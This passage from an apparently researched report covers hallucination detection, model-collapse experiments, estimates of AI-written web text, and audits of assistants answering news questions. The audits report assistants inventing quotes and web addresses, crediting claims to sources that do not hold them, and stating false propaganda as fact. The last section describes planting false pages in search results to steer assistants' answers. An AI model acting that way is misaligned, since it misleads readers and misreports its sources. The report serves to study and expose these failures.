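These percentages do not carry over to ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed on it, so the benchmark consists of known weak spots. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so the selection did not target them directly. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and very few of the prompts concern facts about the world. On prompts without pictures, the top nine models passed between 83% and 97%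 of the families on all 16 attempts. People answered the original prompts correctly 90.8% of the time, but they were not asked the same question 16 times.

More generally, a model can score well on one attempt and still be unreliable in two different ways, only one of which shows up when the question is repeated.

### Using disagreement to detect invented answers

Differences in meaning between repeated answers can be a warning that the model is guessing. If it has learned a fact, its answers should agree in meaning each time it is asked, whereas guesses should differ, like the three dates for Kalai's birthday. The safeguard in Kalai and colleagues' scoring experiment applied this idea in a simple way, by abstaining when two answers disagreed.

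The difficulty is that a model can put the same answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not as answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings. Their method samples ten answers to the same question. A second language model then checks them in pairs, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

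$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, which in the simplest version is the share of the ten answers in that group. If all ten mean the same thing, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if they give ten different dates, it is 2.30. The system can decline to answer or warn the user when the value is high.

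One of their examples is sotorasib, a drug that acts on a particular mutant protein. When asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes named the right mutation, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The two answers look almost the same, so a patient or journalist who saw only one would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored 0.79 on the scale used earlier for detectors, where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.69 for measuring variation in wording alone. The method doesn't have to learn from examples of known errors, so it can deal with new subjects. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions and tested whether new answers agreed with it. This also worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely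 to be true.

The method can raise false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer. It also takes much more computation than answering once, because every question needs ten answers, which must then be compared. The models in the main tests, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are several generations old.

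### Errors that every run repeats

Semantic entropy measures whether an answer is arbitrary, so it can miss a false answer that a model gives consistently. If the training text contains a popular misconception, a model may repeat it in all ten samples. The entropy is then 0, just as it is for a well-known truth. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024).

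Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined these errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gave it at temperature zero and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. They then tested semantic entropy on four models and two question sets, general trivia and school science. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes worse. It can do worse because some correct answers vary a little, which makes them look more suspicious than an error that never varies.

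That result follows almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors that show no disagreement and then looked for disagreement. Two other findings are more informative. Methods that do not rely on repeated answers, including classifiers that read the network's internal activity, also did worse on these errors. In a comparison of nine models of different sizes, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models grow, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that repeating the question can't reveal.

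Reasoning appears to push in the same direction. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, so that nothing else about the model changed. Each answered 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems eight times. Althoubi then calculated how likely it was that two wrong answers to the same problem would coincide. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them are the same, for example, this probability is

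$$\frac{4 \times 3}{5 \times 4} = 60\%$$

Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers coincided 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. On a set of hard science questions with four options, the figures were 61% and 74%. The pattern held when Althoubi compared only problems with at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning.

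Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which the models were right in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average. But when a reasoning model is wrong, a second answer that agrees with the first is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The tests cover mathematics and exam questions, and it is not yet known whether the same happens with facts about people and events.

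Consistency is also a poor way to choose between models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares models' vulnerability to a set of known medical mistakes, allowing for differences in their medical knowledge. The more consistent models were, if anything, more vulnerable. Within a single model, however, consistency on a particular concept did not predict where the model would go wrong.

A second opinion from a different model may catch more errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues added evidence from inside a second model to their best type of detector, its score on self-consistent errors rose, in one case from 0.73 to 0.83. The models in *Humanity's First Exam*, however, often failed on the same prompts, although its creators had looked for prompts on which models fail. Models may also share mistakes that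 are common in their training text. A reliable document is still a better check than any number of further answers.

### When two people ask the same question

If an assistant answers a yes-or-no question about a vaccine or a voting rule correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are random, two people who ask it that question will get opposite answers 32% of the time. Neither has any reason to doubt the answer unless they compare answers.

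A fact-checker who tests the assistant once has an 80% chance of seeing the correct answer and missing the error. Rarer errors are harder to find. If the assistant is wrong in 5% of runs, a checker who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no error. The checker would need 59 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate on that question is below 5%, and that result would hold only for the same wording, model version and search results.

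However, variation can limit the spread of false beliefs. If 10,000 people ask for an obscure person's birthday and the model picks dates evenly across the year, each wrong date reaches about 27 people, and anyone who compares two answers will probably notice the conflict. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, all 10,000 people receive it, and those who compare answers find apparent confirmation. A consistent error therefore seems more likely to become a shared false belief, and semantic entropy also fails to detect it.

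Random errors are hard to prove or disprove afterwards. A screenshot of a false answer can be genuine even if nobody else manages to reproduce it. A company that reruns the question once and gets the right answer has not shown that it has fixed the error.

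## Recursive-training experiments and measurements of AI text on the web

Researchers can study how one model behaves by repeating a question, but to study model collapse they have to train a series of models. The results depend on conditions they choose, such as how much old data each generation keeps. Whether commercial models face similar conditions depends on how much machine-written text is on the web and how much of it reaches their training data.

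### How researchers measure the damage

Most of these experiments track perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of the text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

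Perplexity is an average over tokens, so it is a poor measure of whether a model has kept rare facts. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 11 on a text of 1,000 tokens, one of which is the month of somebody's birth, and give the right month a probability of 90%. If a later model gives that month 0.1% and predicts every other token as well as the first model did, it has lost the fact, but its perplexity rises only to about 11.08.

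### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on Wikipedia text, meaning they trained it a little further. The model then generated continuations of passages from that text, and the researchers trained the next generation on those continuations. Perplexity on the original text got worse when each generation trained only on its predecessor's output, but only slightly worse when a random 10% of the original data was kept in every generation.

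Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. Error rose with each model generation when new synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed roughly level when they were added to the old ones. *Context Collapse* notes that accumulating data also worked for two other kinds of generative model. OpenAI's models had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original dataset, whether or not people wrote it.

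Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models and found the same pattern as in their work with bell curves. The models collapsed when new data replaced the old but stayed stable when the data accumulated. When each generation trained on a fixed-size subset of the accumulated data, performance got worse gradually.

Training on a subset of old and new data is probably closest to what companies do. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) reviews published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. Developers typically reused some earlier training data and added newer web text, though they have disclosed little about their data since 2023. None of these descriptions matches total replacement, the condition that produced the most alarming results.

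*SIGMA* (2026) reports a smaller effect from a milder experiment. Researchers trained a model on a fixed-size mixture of real and synthetic text for 50 generations, restarting from the same base model each time so that only the data could get worse. The variety of the output shrank slightly but steadily.

Because the web contains the output of many models, Vu and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on each other's output for 15 generations. One copy specialised in science questions and the other in school mathematics. When all the new training data was synthetic, the mathematics model's perplexity on its own subject roughly doubled, from about 3 to about 7. When half of the data was synthetic, that perplexity hardly changed, and the science model got better at mathematics because the mathematics model's output contained material that was new to it.

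The two models also became more alike. When half of the data was synthetic, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the answers have the same meaning. If commercial models converge in the same way, asking a second model will become a weaker check on the first. However, the experiment used only small models with narrow specialities, and none of the new data added in each generation came from people.

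### A test on larger models

Sceptics could object that the early experiments used very weak models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. OLMo-2's developers have released its pretraining text, so the researchers could measure the models' perplexity on it.

In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The prompt was either empty or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from the pretraining text. The table shows the range of results across these three prompt lengths.

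| Measure | 7B model, before | 7B model, after three rounds | 13B model, before | 13B model, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on six tests | 59.9 | 58.4–59.0 | 65.3 | 63.1–63.6 |
| Natural Questions, a test of factual recall | 29.0 | 26.0–27.8 | 34.5 | 32.0–33.0 |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 11.8–12.0 | 9.6 | 10.1–10.2 |

The losses are small but consistent. The average score fell in every round of all six series, and perplexity rose in every round but one. To check whether further training itself was the cause, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers had prepared for its second stage of pretraining. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3.

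The loss of variety central to the theory does not seem to explain these declines. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the variety of the synthetic text and how well the models performed afterwards. The quality of the synthetic text did fall. When asked which of two passages would make better training data, GPT-4o chose the original corpus over the 7B model's unprompted writing 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

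A billion tokens is a tiny addition for a model already trained on trillions, and three rounds are too few to show whether the decline would level off. The experiment does show that a reasonably capable model gains nothing from training on its own unfiltered output.

### Whether facts disappear before fluency

A model that loses facts but still writes well is a greater danger to public information than one that produces gibberish, which would mislead few people. Some researchers call this loss of facts knowledge collapse. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, looked for it in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They took 8,000 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each, replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of them with text the model had written, fine-tuned the model on the result, and repeated this for up to 14 generations. They tested each generation with 100 exam questions in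 each of five subjects, including geography, world religions and US history.

The models passed through up to three stages. In the first, they answered about as accurately as before. In the second, accuracy fell, but the models still gave answers in the requested form, often with high probability. In the third, accuracy was close to guessing and the text became incoherent. A model trained only on synthetic data reached the second stage within a few generations and went on to the third. With 50% synthetic data, a model reached the second stage about halfway through the experiment, and with 25%, only near the end.

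One question was about what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. Before any recursive training, the model got it wrong. After four generations of training on half-synthetic data, it gave the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, but by generation 11 it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 98%. A single question therefore shows little about how knowledge decays.

The overall pattern is plausible, but the evidence is limited. With 100 questions per subject, chance alone could easily shift a score by five percentage points. The paper's main text and appendix also define the synthetic share in opposite ways. The main text's definition must be correct, because the run labelled 100% synthetic is the one that ended in gibberish.

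Keisha and colleagues also tried training only on passages about religion. Accuracy on religion questions fell by about 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 when training on general passages. A developer might protect one subject this way, but the comparison does not measure what the model forgot about other subjects.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found a related pattern in post-training. A model that was repeatedly trained on instructions it had written got better at its strong skills and worse at its weak ones. An average score across skills can hide this change.

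These experiments are the most relevant to misinformation, but they do not test the facts that models are most likely to lose. Exam questions cover standard material that many pages repeat, rather than facts that appear on a single page. To measure the loss of such rare facts, researchers would need to know how often each fact they ask about appears in the training text.

### What mixing, filtering and verification change

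Keeping real data in the training mix is the remedy with the most experimental support, but the share of real data may have to stay substantial. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves, for a simple model, that gradually reducing that share fails in the long run. The human-written share of the web is falling, but developers can choose a different mixture for training.

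Another approach, used in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), is to remove machine-written text before training with the help of an AI-text detector. With a perfect detector, recursive training would become ordinary training on human text. Real detectors miss some synthetic text. They also classify text by its origin rather than its accuracy, so they would discard correct synthetic pages and keep false human-written ones.

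Filtering by quality is harder if the model has to judge itself. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* offers a theoretical argument that a model can avoid collapse, even with no real data, by discarding outputs in which it has little confidence. Nakamura and colleagues tested a similar filter by having the 7B model write three times as much text as it needed, then keeping the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text and 59.9 for the original model. The better filters therefore roughly prevented the loss but produced no gain. Such a filter also cannot catch errors that a model makes confidently every time.

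Developers can also change how a model learns from the data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) replaced the standard training loss with a modified one, and models trained with it kept more factual knowledge after five generations of training on accumulated synthetic data.

Verification from outside the model is more powerful because it adds information the model did not have. If a model writes ten solutions to a mathematics problem and a program keeps only the three that reach the known answer, the next model trains on better solutions than the first usually writes. The same method works for computer code, which a program can run and test.

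This largely explains why companies can benefit from synthetic data while naive self-training fails. Nakamura and colleagues point out that the successful studies used carefully designed prompts, selected material for particular tasks and filtered for quality. Often, a strong model writes training text for a smaller one, which can learn things it did not know. Microsoft, for example, used synthetic "textbook" data to train its early Phi models and later added synthetic data to fill gaps in their mathematical reasoning.

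Verification works less well for many facts that matter to the public. A program can check a sum, but it needs a reliable record to check a councillor's birthday or the outcome of a local dispute. A developer could therefore use synthetic data to improve a model's mathematics for years without improving its knowledge of such facts.

### Where the 74% and 50% figures come from

The widely circulated claim that 74% of new web pages contain AI-generated text comes from Law (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*. Law works at Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing. In April 2025 the company ran its own detector on 900,000 English pages that its crawler had just found, one from each site.

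The figure includes any page with some AI text. AI wrote all of the text on 2.5% of the pages, and 71.7% mixed human and AI text. If the published percentages are shares of all pages, as their total suggests, about 38% of pages were more than 40% AI-written.

Ahrefs was about to launch the detector as a product, and the article gives no error rates for it. Even a low error rate matters when any trace of AI text is enough for a page to count as containing it. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written passages, independently of one another, it would flag about a third of human-written pages with 20 passages.

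The claim that AI writes about half of new articles comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. In Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, first published in October 2025, researchers took 43,000 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of it to AI. By this measure, AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. (Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gave the sample as 65,000 web addresses.)

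Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which uses 55,400 articles and averages the results of three detectors. The share of articles written mainly by AI barely changed, from 49.6% in early 2025 to 49.9% in early 2026. Both studies include only pages whose code labels them as articles and gives a publication date, so they leave out most shop pages, forums and personal sites.

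### What detectors get wrong

A detector can flag human text by mistake (a false positive) or miss AI text (a false negative). If *f* is the share of human pages it flags and *s* is the share of AI pages it catches, the true share of AI pages is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Graphite's first detector flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which must have been written by people, and caught 99.4% of articles that GPT-4o had written for the test. If it flagged 50% of new articles, the true share of AI articles would be about 48%. The three newer detectors had false-positive rates between 1.4% and 1.8%, and on average missed at most 2% of AI articles. Errors of this size barely change an estimate near 50%, but would make an estimate near 1% unreliable.

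The false-negative rates are probably too low, because Graphite tested only articles that came straight from a model following a simple prompt, not articles that a person had edited afterwards. Detectors also tend to do worse on ordinary web pages than on benchmark texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open detector from the company Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

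The detector caught about 73% of fully AI-written English text outside its training data, but only 36% of AI text in other languages. Visokay and colleagues estimated these error rates and corrected for them statistically, using different rates for different kinds of page.

### New pages and the whole web

Visokay and colleagues applied their method to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, covering January 2019 to August 2026. By the end of that period, about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

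The AI share of the whole web can keep rising even if the AI share of new articles has levelled off at half, because the web still contains many pages from before ChatGPT. As new pages are added, the overall share moves towards the share among new pages. Estimates appear to disagree mostly because studies count different things.

| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
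| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | More AI than human text | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | AI-written or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | AI-written or substantially edited | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | AI-written or substantially edited | 10% |
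| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-written or AI-edited | 24% |

The third row comes from *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which sampled pages from the Internet Archive. The next two rows come from the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Pew found dates on only 10–15% of pages, and its 35% figure describes only those pages, so its agreement with Dolezal and colleagues may be partly a coincidence.

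The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used the same open detector on pages from the same archive. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but a correction would not close the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and if it caught only 73% of AI pages, Pew's 10% would become about 13%. Other differences between the studies must matter more. They used different cut-offs for flagging a page, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew analysed the full text of each page. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the true share for English is uncertain by a factor of about three. The statistical range that Visokay and colleagues give for their overall estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, does not include this kind of uncertainty.

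Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. They also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Readers therefore probably see less AI text than the overall figure suggests. Graphite likewise reports from a separate study that articles written mainly by AI largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT.

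The forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 still circulates but looks far too high. Even the 74% figure is lower, and it includes pages with only a little AI text. Axios attributes the forecast to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency.

### Whether AI text has made the web less accurate

None of these shares measures how much of the text is false. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims became more common as AI text did, using 33 monthly samples of web pages from August 2022 to May 2025. GPT-4o-mini extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19). Most American adults in the researchers' survey believed that more AI text meant more false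 claims.

The result is evidence against a dramatic fall in accuracy, but the test could not have detected a moderate one. Each person checked claims from five pages, which makes at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. If 10% of claims on human pages and 15% on AI pages were false, an increase in AI text from zero to 35% of pages would raise the overall error rate by less than two percentage points. With fewer than 40 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly rate by about five points.

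The study did find that AI-written and AI-assisted pages were about a third more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were, and that the monthly samples became more alike as the AI share rose. This matters more for collapse than for accuracy, because later models trained on the newest web text may have a narrower range of material to learn from.

### What reaches the training data

Common Crawl is a major source of pretraining text, but developers filter it and combine it with other sources. If their filters favour well-linked sites, the share of AI text in a training set could be closer to 12% than to 24%. Filters that select for clean, fluent prose might raise it. Sources that developers value highly also contain some AI text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI may have written more than 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles.

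Companies rarely describe their recent training data in enough detail for outsiders to measure how much AI text it contains. Nobody appears to have published the share of unintended AI text in the pretraining data of a leading commercial model, or trained two otherwise identical models of that size, one with such text and one without. Training both models would be expensive, but comparing them would directly test the effect of web contamination.

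### Whether any deployed model has collapsed

No published study appears to show that a deployed model has collapsed, and some evidence suggests the opposite. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) tested 27 models on 155 topics connected with 12 countries and extracted 70 million claims from their answers. The variety of those claims increased substantially over three years, while AI text was spreading across the web. Scores on short factual tests have also risen.

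Synthetic text may still have done some harm despite these trends. Better training methods and more computing power could have outweighed it, and a wider variety of claims may include more false ones. In the same study, larger models produced less varied output than smaller ones, and on country-specific topics, the models tended to reflect English-language sources more than local-language ones.

Dolezal and colleagues argue that AI text is now common enough online to make model collapse an empirical concern rather than a theoretical risk, because future models will inevitably train on a large amount of it. They expect the main effect in pretraining, since post-training mostly uses newly generated data or tasks with their own feedback. They acknowledge that researchers do not know whether the damage seen when one model trains on its own output would persist when many different models contribute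 text to the web.

Sceptics have a stronger case against sudden, general collapse. The severe failures occurred when researchers discarded all or most of the real data, and companies have no reason to do that. They still have their older archives, can compare each new model with the last before releasing it, and can reject a dataset that makes the model worse. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, says that evidence on whether collapse exists and how severe it is remains fragmented because studies use different measures and tools.

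A slow loss of obscure knowledge is harder to dismiss. Old archives cannot supply new facts about small places and little-known people. Such facts often appear on less prominent websites, where AI text is also spreading fastest. A company that compares average scores before a release might not notice the loss. Outsiders would also struggle to identify it, because a wrong answer about a village's history does not show whether the right page was lost from the training data or was never there.

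## Audits: what deployed assistants tell people about news and public affairs

The experiments above mostly tested models without web search, often on questions researchers chose for their difficulty. People who ask AI about the news use deployed assistants, which usually search the web first and cite some of what they find. Broadcasters, fact-checkers and journalists have audited these assistants by asking them about current affairs and grading the replies. The reported failure rates range from 7% to 90%, mainly because the auditors asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

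### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits together with the BBC. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They chose questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster also told the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

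The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists graded 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant had added to a broadcaster's reporting. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, the graders did not know which assistant had written each answer. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81%.

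| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers with any significant issue, not just false ones. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with rates between 18% and 22% across the four assistants. Gemini stood out because of its sourcing. The other three averaged 34% for any significant issue and 18% for sourcing.

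The test itself may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. In 54% of its answers, the graders found an incorrect or unverifiable claim about a source. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked about the Los Angeles fires, for example, Gemini credited its account to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The EBU suggests Gemini may have been responding to the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material. Ordinary users rarely add such an instruction, so they would presumably see fewer false credits. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, which makes them hard for anyone to check.

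The results also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The second question calls for judgement, so two careful graders could disagree about whether an answer was misleading.

The EBU could look for a trend only in the BBC's results, because the BBC had already tested the same four assistants in December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to put down to chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much the assistants improved.

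The graders' employers had an interest in the outcome. Assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences, CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, and the EBU used the results to demand more control over how AI companies use its members' work. This interest is little reason to doubt the plain factual errors, because the EBU printed many of them next to the correct information, but it is more reason to be cautious about judgements such as whether an answer gave enough context.

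The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed by December 2026. The figures therefore describe products from mid-2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

### Sorting the errors by cause

The broadcasters graded answers by the kind of problem a reader would notice, not by its cause. Their examples fall into five groups by cause, and only some of the examples are hallucinations.

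| Cause | Example from the EBU study | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Perplexity supplied two quotes about a strike by Birmingham refuse workers that the BBC could not find anywhere | Yes |
| Misreading a good source | Gemini described US tariffs as covering "fentanyl-related items", when the page it cited explained that they were a penalty for inaction on fentanyl trafficking | Yes, because no source made the claim |
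| Outdated knowledge | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current Pope five weeks after he died | No, because the statement was once true |
| Bad source | Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute | No, because the material came from the source |
| Missing attribution | Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without giving a source | Not unless the claim is also false |

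Invented quotes may be the most damaging of these errors for journalism, because readers can repeat them as someone's actual words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the quotes, including real ones that the assistant had reworded or attributed to the wrong speaker. Several assistants also made up web addresses on broadcasters' sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject might think NRK had quietly deleted an article.

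Assistants that can search the web still sometimes give outdated information. Copilot gave the date of Pope Francis's death and named him as the current Pope in the same answer. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The article was accurate when the BBC published it, but Copilot treated it as current.

Some errors have more than one cause. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, although two had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Outdated knowledge may have led to the denial, but Gemini then invented an explanation, suggesting that the user had confused the news with a science fiction film.

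An earlier audit, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether assistants could identify the source of a news excerpt. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries in total, using only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools seldom declined when they could not answer, and some invented links. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee correct citations. The products are now out of date, but the comparison with Google was unusually fair because the search engine could do the task.

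More recent evidence suggests that missing citations are much more common than fabricated claims, at least in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in these summaries. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked a citation. Google replied that an Overview may combine several pages and the results of several related searches.

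The EBU did not publish a count of errors by cause, so we cannot tell from its figures how often the assistants hallucinated. The 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems is roughly the most that could contain serious false statements made up by an assistant, since it also includes outdated facts and errors copied from web pages. Invented links would add to that total, because the graders counted them under sourcing.

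### Asking the same questions every day

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) is the first report from the project. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers compared the replies with answers they had prepared and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which covers balance and whether a reply spreads misinformation.

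The results were mixed but more favourable than the EBU's headline suggests. The models answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claim associated with the more sensitive civic questions.

The chatbots repeatedly made mistakes about details that vary by date or place. Some presented an old policy or figure as current. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules, so an answer that was correct for most readers could still mislead some. Full Fact points out that these mistakes can affect people's rights and entitlements, so they may do more harm than an error about a distant event.

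In a handful of cases, a model was clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. With ten weeks of daily answers, researchers can distinguish a lasting error from one that disappears the next day, but they cannot tell which of the causes described earlier made an answer change.

Full Fact (2026) had got much worse results in a test published in August. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family, both before and after publishing its own fact checks. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports "dozens of major errors" in total. After the fact checks were online, some answers were correct and cited them, but others still contained errors.

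OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used older models and had reached them through an API, the interface programmers use. The objection about the API is reasonable, because a consumer app may add web search and further instructions that can change the same model's answers. The August errors therefore show what those models could produce, but they are a poor guide to how often app users saw such errors.

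The results of the two tests probably differ more because of the questions than because of two months of progress. Government websites explain the rules on voter ID, and many reliable pages repeat them, but there may be no reliable page about a fake image that appeared yesterday.

### How planted pages reach an answer

An assistant with retrieval tends to give answers that agree with the pages its search returns, and it often links to them. Anyone who can get a false page into the search results can therefore influence the answer without access to the model.

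It is easiest to get false claims into assistants' answers when reliable outlets have not covered the subject. Newsrooms seldom report that something did not happen, at least in the first few days, so a search for an invented event mostly finds pages that promote it. Huang's review described how readily models accept a coherent false account when they have no other. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and write for visibility in search, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

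During the conflict between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 chatbots about it six days after the first such claim appeared, and six of them presented it as fact. The automated accounts of Perplexity and Grok on the social network X also publicly told users that it was true.

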